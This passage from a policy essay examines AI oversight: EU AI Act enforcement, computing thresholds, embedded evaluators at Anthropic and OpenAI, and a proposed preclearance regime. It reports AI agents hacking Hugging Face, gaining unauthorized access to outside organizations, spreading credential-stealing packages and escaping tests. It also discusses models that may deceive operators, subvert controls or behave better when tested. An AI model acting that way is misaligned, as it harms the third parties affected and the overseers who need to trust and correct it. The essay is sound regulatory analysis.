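| Document | What it says about systemic risk | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers must assess and mitigate it | Yes |
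| Code of Practice | Signers write a safety framework, test for listed risks and report the results | No, but following it is a way to show compliance with the Act |
| Commission guidelines | They explain which models the duties cover and how the Commission reads the Act | No, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them |

If a company is about to release a model with strong hacking skills, Article 55 requires it to deal with the risk. The Code is more specific and lists cyberattacks by a model among the risks that signers must address. The company must set criteria in its framework for how much risk it will accept, assess the model against them, and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its evaluation results must cover the model when "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to bring out everything it can do.

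The guidelines help the company work out whether the law applies to its model and what the Commission will expect. None of the three documents sets a level of hacking ability at which the company must stop. The company first sets that level itself, as it does in California, but the Commission, unlike California's Attorney General, can challenge its decision.

Only the EU AI Act is law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that neither the Code nor the guidelines bind companies or courts, although together they are the most authoritative interpretation of the Act until a court rules. A company that breaks the Code has not automatically broken the Act, and one that refuses to sign the Code must still obey Article 55 but can show compliance in other ways.

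The Commission has given companies reasons to sign. It has said that signers will get "increased trust", while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to explain themselves in more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Under this arrangement, the Commission can revise its guidelines much faster than the EU can amend a statute, and companies get fairly detailed advice without legislators having to write it into law. But companies are free to ignore the most detailed text, so to punish a breach, the Commission must persuade judges that the general words of Article 55 required the particular precaution the company left out.

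### What the AI Office can demand

Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has had three main powers, which Christoph describes as escalating steps. The AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market.

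The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

A company can also be fined just for refusing to provide information, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent of revenue for such refusals, but Article 101 of the Act puts them under the same 3 percent maximum.) This power matters under a law made of principles because an official can't tell whether a company has dealt adequately with a risk without knowing what the company found and what it did about it.

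The Act also lets the Commission turn a principle into a rule for one company. During talks with the AI Office, a developer can offer specific commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make those commitments legally binding and close the matter. If Anthropic had made its promise to pause in this way, it could not have dropped the promise just by publishing a new version of its policy.

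Amendments known as the AI Omnibus changed other parts of the Act in 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models or the August 2026 starting date. They also made the office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems that are part of very large online platforms.

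The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, 2026, sets out how developers must give access to their models, how the Commission chooses experts, and how a company can respond before the Commission fines it.

### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission didn't ask every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some.

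The investigation became more specific in October, when the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems had carried out several cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). One was the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026).

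None of these accounts mentions a fine, a compulsory evaluation or an order to withdraw a model. That is a modest start, but calling it inaction after four months would be unfair. The European Commission had said it would normally begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers when these were not enough. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, began similarly, with several cases opened in the first year but no fines imposed.

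Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the harder question of whether the Act applies at all to hacks by models that escape while a developer is testing them. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts such tests outside the AI Office's authority.

The Hugging Face incident shows why the answer could matter. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the main model involved. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI's report then had to cover the unreleased model too. It also points out that the Act requires developers to run adversarial tests, in which testers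 try to make a model misbehave. It would be odd for a law to require dangerous tests but not cover a model that escaped from one.

That is a sensible reading, but it depends on the chance involvement of a model that was being prepared for market. If all the models involved had been internal, the exemption would be much harder to overcome. A developer could keep its most dangerous model for its own use and argue that Article 55 didn't apply, however badly it managed the risk.

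Staffing may limit the AI Office as much as the law does. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people just for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Principles require more supervision than rules, because officials have to understand each company's reasoning before judging whether it was good enough.

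### A threshold that a dangerous model can miss

The clearest rule in frontier AI law is the computing threshold that determines which models are covered. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and it is much easier to verify than a claim about what the model can do.

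But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because training methods improve. For example, a developer might need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can break into a hospital's computers, and California's law would cover that model. If a rival found a method a year later that needed a quarter as much computing, it could train an equally dangerous model with 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The second model would fall below California's threshold, so the law wouldn't treat it as a frontier model.

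Unlike the rival in this example, a company trying to avoid the law could stop training just below the threshold, or train a small model on the answers of a large one, which can pass on much of the large model's ability. It could also let the model work longer on each problem, since the threshold covers only the computing used in training.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already exclude models that cause incidents. LawAI notes that public information doesn't show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was above the threshold, and it expects that models below it will soon be more capable than today's best. It proposes attaching the duty to report incidents to the developer, so that a company with one frontier model would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models.

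The threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Office could spend its time on models years behind the frontier. The Voting Rights Act's coverage formula was both too broad and too narrow, covering Alaska but missing Texas.

The EU has reduced the problem by backing up its rule with a principle. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the Commission can do this after an alert from the panel of independent scientists who advise the AI Office. It can consider the size of the training data and the number of users, as well as computing power. The threshold then sorts most models with little effort, and officials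 use their judgment on the exceptions. But officials have to notice those exceptions, and a company has little reason to point out that its small model is unusually dangerous.

Another approach uses a threshold only to decide which models developers must register. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes a proposal under which developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they had trained and tested each one and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. The original 2023 proposal set the threshold just above the largest model then available. The threshold was meant to mark the point beyond which the government didn't know what existed, rather than the point where models became dangerous, and to move as the technology advanced.

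A crude threshold does less damage in this role. If it wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer has some paperwork to do. The government still misses a dangerous model that the threshold wrongly excludes, but nobody has certified that model as safe on the basis of its small size.

### How little "adequate" can mean

A principle sets no numerical threshold for a developer to stay below, but a developer can still comply while achieving very little. Suppose a law requires "adequate" measures to keep risk at an acceptable level. A company might decide that a new model's risk is acceptable if the model is not much more dangerous than those competitors already sell. This sounds reasonable, since withholding the model would make the public only slightly safer.

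If every company reasons this way, the standard falls with each release. Suppose each company treats a new model as comparable if it is up to 10 percent riskier than the last one released. After ten releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times its starting level, even though no single step looked unreasonable. The 10 percent figure is invented, but the problem would arise with any standard that measures a company only against its rivals.

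A company can also define the danger narrowly. It might show that its model refuses 95 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack and call the safeguard adequate, even though an attacker can ask again. Or it might report that it found no evidence of a dangerous ability after using a test too easy to reveal one. Each statement could be true, and a regulator without access to the model might not see what was wrong with it.

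Southern registrars abused both kinds of law, the rule-like literacy test and the vague "good character" requirement. In each case, the registrars applied the law that should have controlled their own conduct. A developer that decides whether its own safeguards are adequate is in a similar position, though its motive is usually money or speed rather than a wish to defeat the law.

Regulators can make a principle harder to weaken without replacing it with a full set of rules. They can publish examples of what they consider inadequate. They can require a developer to state, before testing, which result would stop a release, so that it can't choose a convenient standard after seeing the score. They can also require a fixed baseline for comparison, such as the risk without any AI model, which would prevent the gradual slide in the example above.

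Courts would also make the principle a little more like a rule each time a judge explained why a company's precautions were inadequate, because other companies would then know what to avoid. But there are few frontier developers and lawsuits are long, so courts may not decide many cases before the technology changes.

### Intent, result or procedure

Legislators also have to decide what counts as a breach. They can judge a developer by its intent, by the outcome, or by whether it followed the required steps. The Hugging Face hack would be judged quite differently under each test.

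A law that required proof of bad intent would probably not cover the OpenAI case, since nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company. Intent was hard to prove in voting rights cases because officials could hide it, but in AI the larger problem is that a developer can cause a disaster without intending harm. Negligence is a more useful test because it requires proof only that the company was careless. Under the AI Act, the Commission can impose fines for negligent violations as well as intentional ones. But judging negligence requires deciding what a careful developer would have done, which again raises the question of what "adequate" means.

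Results are easier to see, and the AI Act's duty to report "serious incidents" relies on them. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added duties for general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so the definition, read literally, doesn't cover the Hugging Face hack, which did no physical damage.

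The Commission's guidelines try to fill this gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice does much the same for companies that have signed it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. When a non-binding document supplies the missing part of a definition, a company can reasonably doubt whether it has to comply.

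A results test has a deeper weakness for catastrophic risks, because an AI catastrophe might happen only once. Congress could ask courts to judge a voting rule by its effects because elections take place every few years and produce evidence. If an AI law applies only after the deaths or the billion dollars in damage, a court can punish the developer, provided both are still functioning, but the law has failed at its main purpose of preventing the catastrophe.

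LawAI has a good answer to this in its recommendations for amending SB 53. It would require developers to report certain events whether or not they caused harm, including the theft of an unreleased model's weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. These events are still results, but they happen earlier, when there may be time to act. They are also easier to identify than an increase in "catastrophic risk", which is part of what developers must now judge under SB 53. To cover unlisted dangers, developers would also have to report any other incident they considered important to public safety, and the state could add categories by regulation.

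Procedural duties can be enforced earliest. An official can check whether a developer ran a test, reported the result and made someone responsible for acting on it, without waiting for an accident or proving a motive. Most of the Code of Practice takes this form. But a company can go through the steps without learning anything. Schuett and colleagues warn that rules can encourage such box-ticking, and that future models may be able to deceive their operators, which would make their safety very hard to evaluate. A developer could then carry out every required test honestly and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model's safety.

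Following a procedural rule should not be a complete defense. If a developer's model has passed every test but the developer has other evidence that it is dangerous, such as an escape during training, a general duty to keep risk acceptable should still apply. Detailed rules would make routine failures easy to detect, and the general duty would cover cases the rules' drafters did not foresee. Europe has begun to combine the two. The weakest point in its approach is the exemption for testing, since the most serious known failures in the summer of 2026 happened during tests.

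## Who should check AI developers, and should models need approval in advance?

The EU's AI Office can order a developer to open a model for inspection. In China, developers must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, although the assessment deals mostly with forbidden content, much of it political. In Britain and the United States, outsiders who test frontier models for severe dangers generally have access because the developers agreed to give it.

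### Testing by invitation

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the science ministry and funded by taxpayers. Its staff test leading models for skills such as hacking, often before release, and publish some of the results. But the government said at the start that the institute was not a regulator, and gave it no power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

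Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. It also began as a safety institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024.

Public money makes both institutes independent of the developers, but not of politicians who want AI companies to invest in their countries. Both also have less power than the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which couldn't enforce the Voting Rights Act but could subpoena witnesses.

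Private evaluators have worked in much the same way. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant", so it decided how much the public learned.

Testing a nearly finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model with goals its developer didn't intend could run without permission inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor long before any customer used the model. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

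The nonprofit evaluator METR tried a different approach in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed all four companies over the same month, whether or not they were about to release anything. A company can't avoid this kind of review by keeping its most dangerous model internal, but it can decline to take part.

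### METR at Anthropic

After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. It also mentioned the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

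Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples of what can be redacted. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

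METR's first large report from inside Anthropic came out three weeks later. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It estimated that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

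Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The worry is legitimate, but it covers almost anything worth knowing about how a company builds its models. The assessment had begun in August, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, a broader power than the one it described in October. METR could at least describe what was missing.

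In September, before the companies published these terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, some of them were socially close to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The point about social ties is fair by the standards of financial auditing, though METR disclosed the ties itself and has since told the public how much evidence Anthropic removed.

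Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot send its examiners home, and their agency can order it to change what it does. METR can only publish. (In that respect it has more freedom than bank examiners, whose reports are generally confidential.)

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's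 own tests for deception and similar problems.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little new information about OpenAI.

OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee would probably hesitate to warn Apollo about a manager under these terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group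 Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of non-public information, though Transluce may say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

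Reports may come out late as well as incomplete. OpenAI's protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use, but it is much harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own policy.

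The most damaging restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI didn't intend to release the main model behind the Hugging Face hack. If Transluce found a similar danger in another internal-only model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

| | Legal power over developers | Money | Publication | How access can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
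| UK AI Security Institute | None to compel testing | Taxpayers | Publishes some results | The developer stops cooperating |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None to compel testing | Taxpayers | Publishes some results | The developer stops cooperating |
| METR at Anthropic | None | No payment for its first assessment | No veto, but Anthropic can redact set categories | No law obliges Anthropic to continue |
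| Transluce at OpenAI | None | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI can request redactions, and internal-only models are off limits | The pilot ends after six weeks |

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but says they do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". The pilots could produce valuable findings, and later legislators will learn from them what a useful inspection requires. But the pilots are a poor substitute for a legal right to inspect, because a developer is most likely to stop cooperating when an evaluator has found something serious.

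### Licenses, approvals and bans

In May 2023, Altman himself suggested a stronger arrangement to the U.S. Senate, in which an agency would license work on AI above a certain level of ability and could revoke the license. Supporters like licensing because it gives officials power over a company before anything goes wrong. Critics answer that large companies can afford the paperwork and would be glad to see smaller rivals struggle with it. A high revenue threshold, like the one in California and New York, would remove much of that problem, but a small company with a dangerous model would then need no license.

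Other proposals borrow from drug regulation. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued for adapting this system to AI. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, illustrates the case for requiring approval in advance. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence, so the drug never went on general sale in the United States.

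The usual objection to requiring approval for drugs in advance is that patients also die while waiting for good ones. Officials hear more about a bad drug they approved than about a good one they delayed, so they may be too cautious. Advance approval is also harder for AI, because a drug trial can measure how often a treatment harms people much like its future patients, while a general-purpose model will do work that nobody thought to test.

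The FDA's control over experiments is more relevant to AI than its control over sales, which supporters of the FDA model tend to emphasize. A company must normally give the agency 30 days' notice before first testing a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to switch off its models' safety filters and test how well they could hack.

Governments could also license private auditors and require developers to hire them. Hadfield, who described the registration proposal, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Private firms can afford to hire specialists, and competing auditors may invent better tests. But a developer may choose the auditor least likely to cause trouble.

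Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied this problem among industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

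The experiment suggests that how auditors get their work matters a great deal, although pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It would be better to fund evaluation through a levy on developers and have a public office assign the auditors.

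In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The strongest reason for a ban is that an approval office could mistakenly approve a model that humans cannot control, and it might be impossible to correct that mistake.

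That November, Reason magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill covers systems people already use. If so, Congress could narrow the definitions. Developers abroad would be a harder problem, because an American ban would not bind them. A ban also needs inspectors as much as a licensing system does, to find out whether a company is secretly training a forbidden model.

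### An AI version of preclearance

An AI law could adapt the Voting Rights Act's preclearance to dangerous models without requiring approval for every chatbot.

Officials should be able to measure whatever triggers the need for approval. A new AI safety office could publish tests for hacking, biological weapons and the ability to carry out AI research, and require approval for models that score above a set level. It could also require approval for a model trained with four times as much computing power as the company's last approved one, in case the tests missed something.

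The office should run the tests itself or assign an evaluator, because companies can interpret their own thresholds in their favor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Under a preclearance law, the resolution of that disagreement would determine whether the company had to stop and seek approval.

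Until it had approval, a company could keep training the model in a sealed environment, but it could not release the model, let staff use it for ordinary work, or run risky tests with the safeguards off. It would also need approval to weaken any safeguard that an earlier approval depended on.

Advance approval would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Voting Rights Act put it on a covered county that wanted to change a voting rule. The county could use a map and a census as evidence, but the science of losing control of AI is at a very early stage, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature.

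The law should list narrow claims that someone can test, for example that an independent team spent two weeks trying to break out of the sealed environment and failed. The office could not honestly approve any model if the law required proof of safety, and it would approve almost every model if the developer's best argument were enough. The office would keep a general power to object to other dangers, but would have to give its reasons in writing. It should also compare each model's risk with a fixed level, not with the risk of the last model approved.

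The office might have 30 days to decide on internal use and 60 on release, starting when the file is complete. Under the Voting Rights Act, counties could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That rule is too risky for a model whose weights the company plans to publish, because nobody can recall the copies. But if a missed deadline meant refusal, an understaffed office could block a model forever without explaining why. A reasonable compromise would let the company respond to a missed deadline by offering the model to vetted customers and asking a court to order a decision on full release.

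A clean record is weaker evidence about an AI developer than it was about a county seeking to leave preclearance under the Voting Rights Act, because a developer's next model may have abilities that none of its earlier models had. Companies with clean records for three years could skip approval for minor updates, but they would always need it for a model that crossed the trigger score.

The law could expire after six years unless Congress renewed it, so Congress would have to reconsider whether the country still needed it. The office, rather than Congress, should set the test scores that trigger the law, and should update them much more often. Otherwise Congress could renew the law and leave the old numbers in place, as it did with the Voting Rights Act in 2006. If the office failed to publish new scores on time, the old ones should stay in force so that the law would still have a trigger.

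The law should also let members of the public sue a developer that never applied for approval. A judge can easily decide whether a company applied, without having to decide whether its model is safe.

### One model's path to release

Suppose a company called Larkspur is training a model, L5. All the dates and numbers here are invented.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 1 | Larkspur tells the office that it has started training L5. |
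| April 10 | The office's testers find that L5 can solve 64 of 100 hacking tasks. The trigger is 50. |
| April 20 | Larkspur applies to use L5 internally. |
| May 18 | The office objects because Larkspur's monitoring missed 9 of 60 staged attempts to reach the internet. |
| June 8 | Larkspur applies again with better monitoring, which missed 1 of 60. |
| July 1 | The office approves internal use, but not on computers connected to the internet. |
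| August 3 | Larkspur applies to release L5. |
| September 28 | The office approves the release, with advanced hacking help only for vetted security firms. |

The office's first decision probably mattered more than its last, because it made Larkspur fix its monitoring before its staff could use L5. Under a law that covered only release, staff could have started using it in April with monitoring that missed 15 percent of the attempts.

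The process is slow, however. The office had an application under review for 107 days, about three and a half months. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek placed its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. If Larkspur had a similar lead, the reviews would use up more than half of it, and possibly all. They would also delay any benefits of L5, including for security firms that could use it to find weaknesses before criminals did.

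Waiting for approval would do somewhat less harm than it seems, because a careful company would have spent part of the time testing and repairing L5 anyway, and the office could let hospitals or security firms use it earlier under supervision. If competitors abroad were close behind, though, the office would face heavy pressure to hurry. Agreements with other countries would help more than a shorter deadline, which would mostly give reviewers less time to find problems.

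Staffing is another weak point. METR's study of one question at one company took about 28 weeks of full-time work. If five developers each submitted four models a year, and the office examined five risks in each at the same depth, it would need about 60 specialists, not counting lawyers, managers or the extra work of second applications. Some questions would take less work than METR's. A levy on developers could easily pay for 60 people, but the office would be competing with those developers to hire from a small field. An office with a dozen reviewers would have to approve most applications largely on trust.

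Official testing can go wrong too. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, while evaluating OpenAI models. Files for exploiting security flaws had ended up on a server open to the internet, though the setup didn't work. The institute stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour. The next day Irregular, a private evaluator, told OpenAI about an incident in its own tests. The institute's quick response is reassuring, but an approval office that ran the most dangerous tests would need to meet the same containment rules as the developers, and someone outside the office should check that it did.

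Approval would not catch every failure before release either. L5 might become dangerous in March, before the first scheduled test, and training it in a sealed environment would protect the public only if the seal held. The office could reduce this risk by testing more often and inspecting the environment before training began. Models may also behave better when a situation looks like a test than they would in ordinary use, which makes the results less reliable. The office should therefore give the most weight to evidence that Larkspur could contain and shut down L5 if it misbehaved, and require Larkspur to report any escape at once, even if it harmed nobody.

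## How far can the history of one amendment guide AI law?

The history of the Fifteenth Amendment is a single case. Black southerners held a right that courts recognized, lost the use of it, and recovered it only after Congress added specific rules and federal officials to enforce them. This pattern might be common to written rights, or it might reflect only the politics of race in the American South. Research on other rights suggests that much of the pattern is general, but it may not extend to AI safety, which is not much like voting.

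### Rights with an organization behind them

In *How constitutional rights matter* (2020), Chilton and Versteeg tested whether writing a right into a constitution improves people's lives. They combined statistics from around the world with survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of five countries. Their database, described in *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, covers 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. The number of rights in constitutions grew greatly over that period. A country at the 10th percentile for number of constitutional rights had 4 in 1946 and 24 in 2016.

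They studied eight rights and made four increasingly strict comparisons for each. For the right to form a union, they first compared countries that had the right with countries that didn't. Then they compared the five years before each country adopted it with the five years after. Next they added a control group of countries that had not changed that right in the same period. Finally, they adjusted for other factors that could affect both the constitution and the treatment of workers. Workers' freedoms slowly declined in the control countries but improved in those that adopted the right.

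Freedom of religion and the right to form political parties were also associated with better outcomes. Free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture, and the rights to education and healthcare were not.

Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, attribute the difference to the coordination needed to punish a government. Citizens have to agree that the government has crossed a line, and each has to trust that others will join the protest or lawsuit. A union or church already has leaders, members and a reason to fight. Linos, discussing the book in a law review, calls such groups "built-in advocates". Even these groups can only slow down a government determined to repress them.

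These associations do not prove cause. A country with strong unions may be more likely both to write union rights into its constitution and to respect them. The five-year window is also short. By that measure, the Fifteenth Amendment would probably have counted as a success, because Black men were voting in large numbers in 1875, but their voting later collapsed.

The eight rights did not include voting. A person can cast a ballot alone, but a political party has a strong interest in protecting its own voters, and federal enforcement in the South was strongest while the Republican Party needed Black votes there. People exposed to AI risks have no such ally by default, since they can be at risk without belonging to any organization, while the developers are few, rich and well organized.

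This strengthens the case for an enforcement body, which could do some of what a union does for workers. It also favors specific rules, because people can more easily agree that a developer has broken them.

### What courts achieve alone

In *The Hollow Hope*, the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that courts rarely bring about major social reform by themselves. His best-known example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court declared segregated public schools unconstitutional. In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, he answers his critics by pointing out that school segregation had hardly changed a decade later. It gave way after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and an education law in 1965 and the executive branch proved willing to enforce them, which put segregated districts at risk of losing their federal money.

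Some critics blame the justices for being timid, because in 1955 they told schools to desegregate only "with all deliberate speed". Rosenberg replies that the Court's voting-rights decisions used clear, strong language but also changed little. *Lane v. Wilson*, the 1939 ruling against Oklahoma's replacement for the grandfather clause, fits his description well.

Balkinization's *Not So Hollow Hope* (2007) objects that litigation does work in several important cases, and that serious movements use it to gain leverage elsewhere. Rosenberg says he looked for such indirect effects and didn't find them. The history of voting supports his critics on this point. The Justice Department's lawsuits before 1965 got few people registered, but they left a record of proven discrimination that helped the Voting Rights Act pass Congress and survive challenge in the Supreme Court. But Congress had authorized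 those lawsuits, so they do not show what courts can do alone.

Rosenberg accepts that other kinds of lawsuits, such as those over asbestos, unsafe cars and tobacco, change behavior. Those suits are a closer parallel to AI than *Brown* is. A manufacturer that keeps losing lawsuits loses money, while a southern school board that defied a court often pleased its voters. Lawsuits under a general duty of care might therefore change the behavior of AI developers more than litigation changed that of southern registrars. But product suits usually follow injuries, so they would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

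Courts are better at stopping change than at producing it, as Democracy Journal's *Keep Fearing the Supreme Court* argues using examples that include the Voting Rights Act. Judges needed the cooperation of hundreds of hostile officials to register Black voters, but they could end preclearance in 2013 just by striking down the coverage formula. A general AI principle with no statute behind it would depend on judges to produce change, which they do poorly. A statute could be struck down, so its drafters have to plan for a challenge.

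### Why anyone obeys

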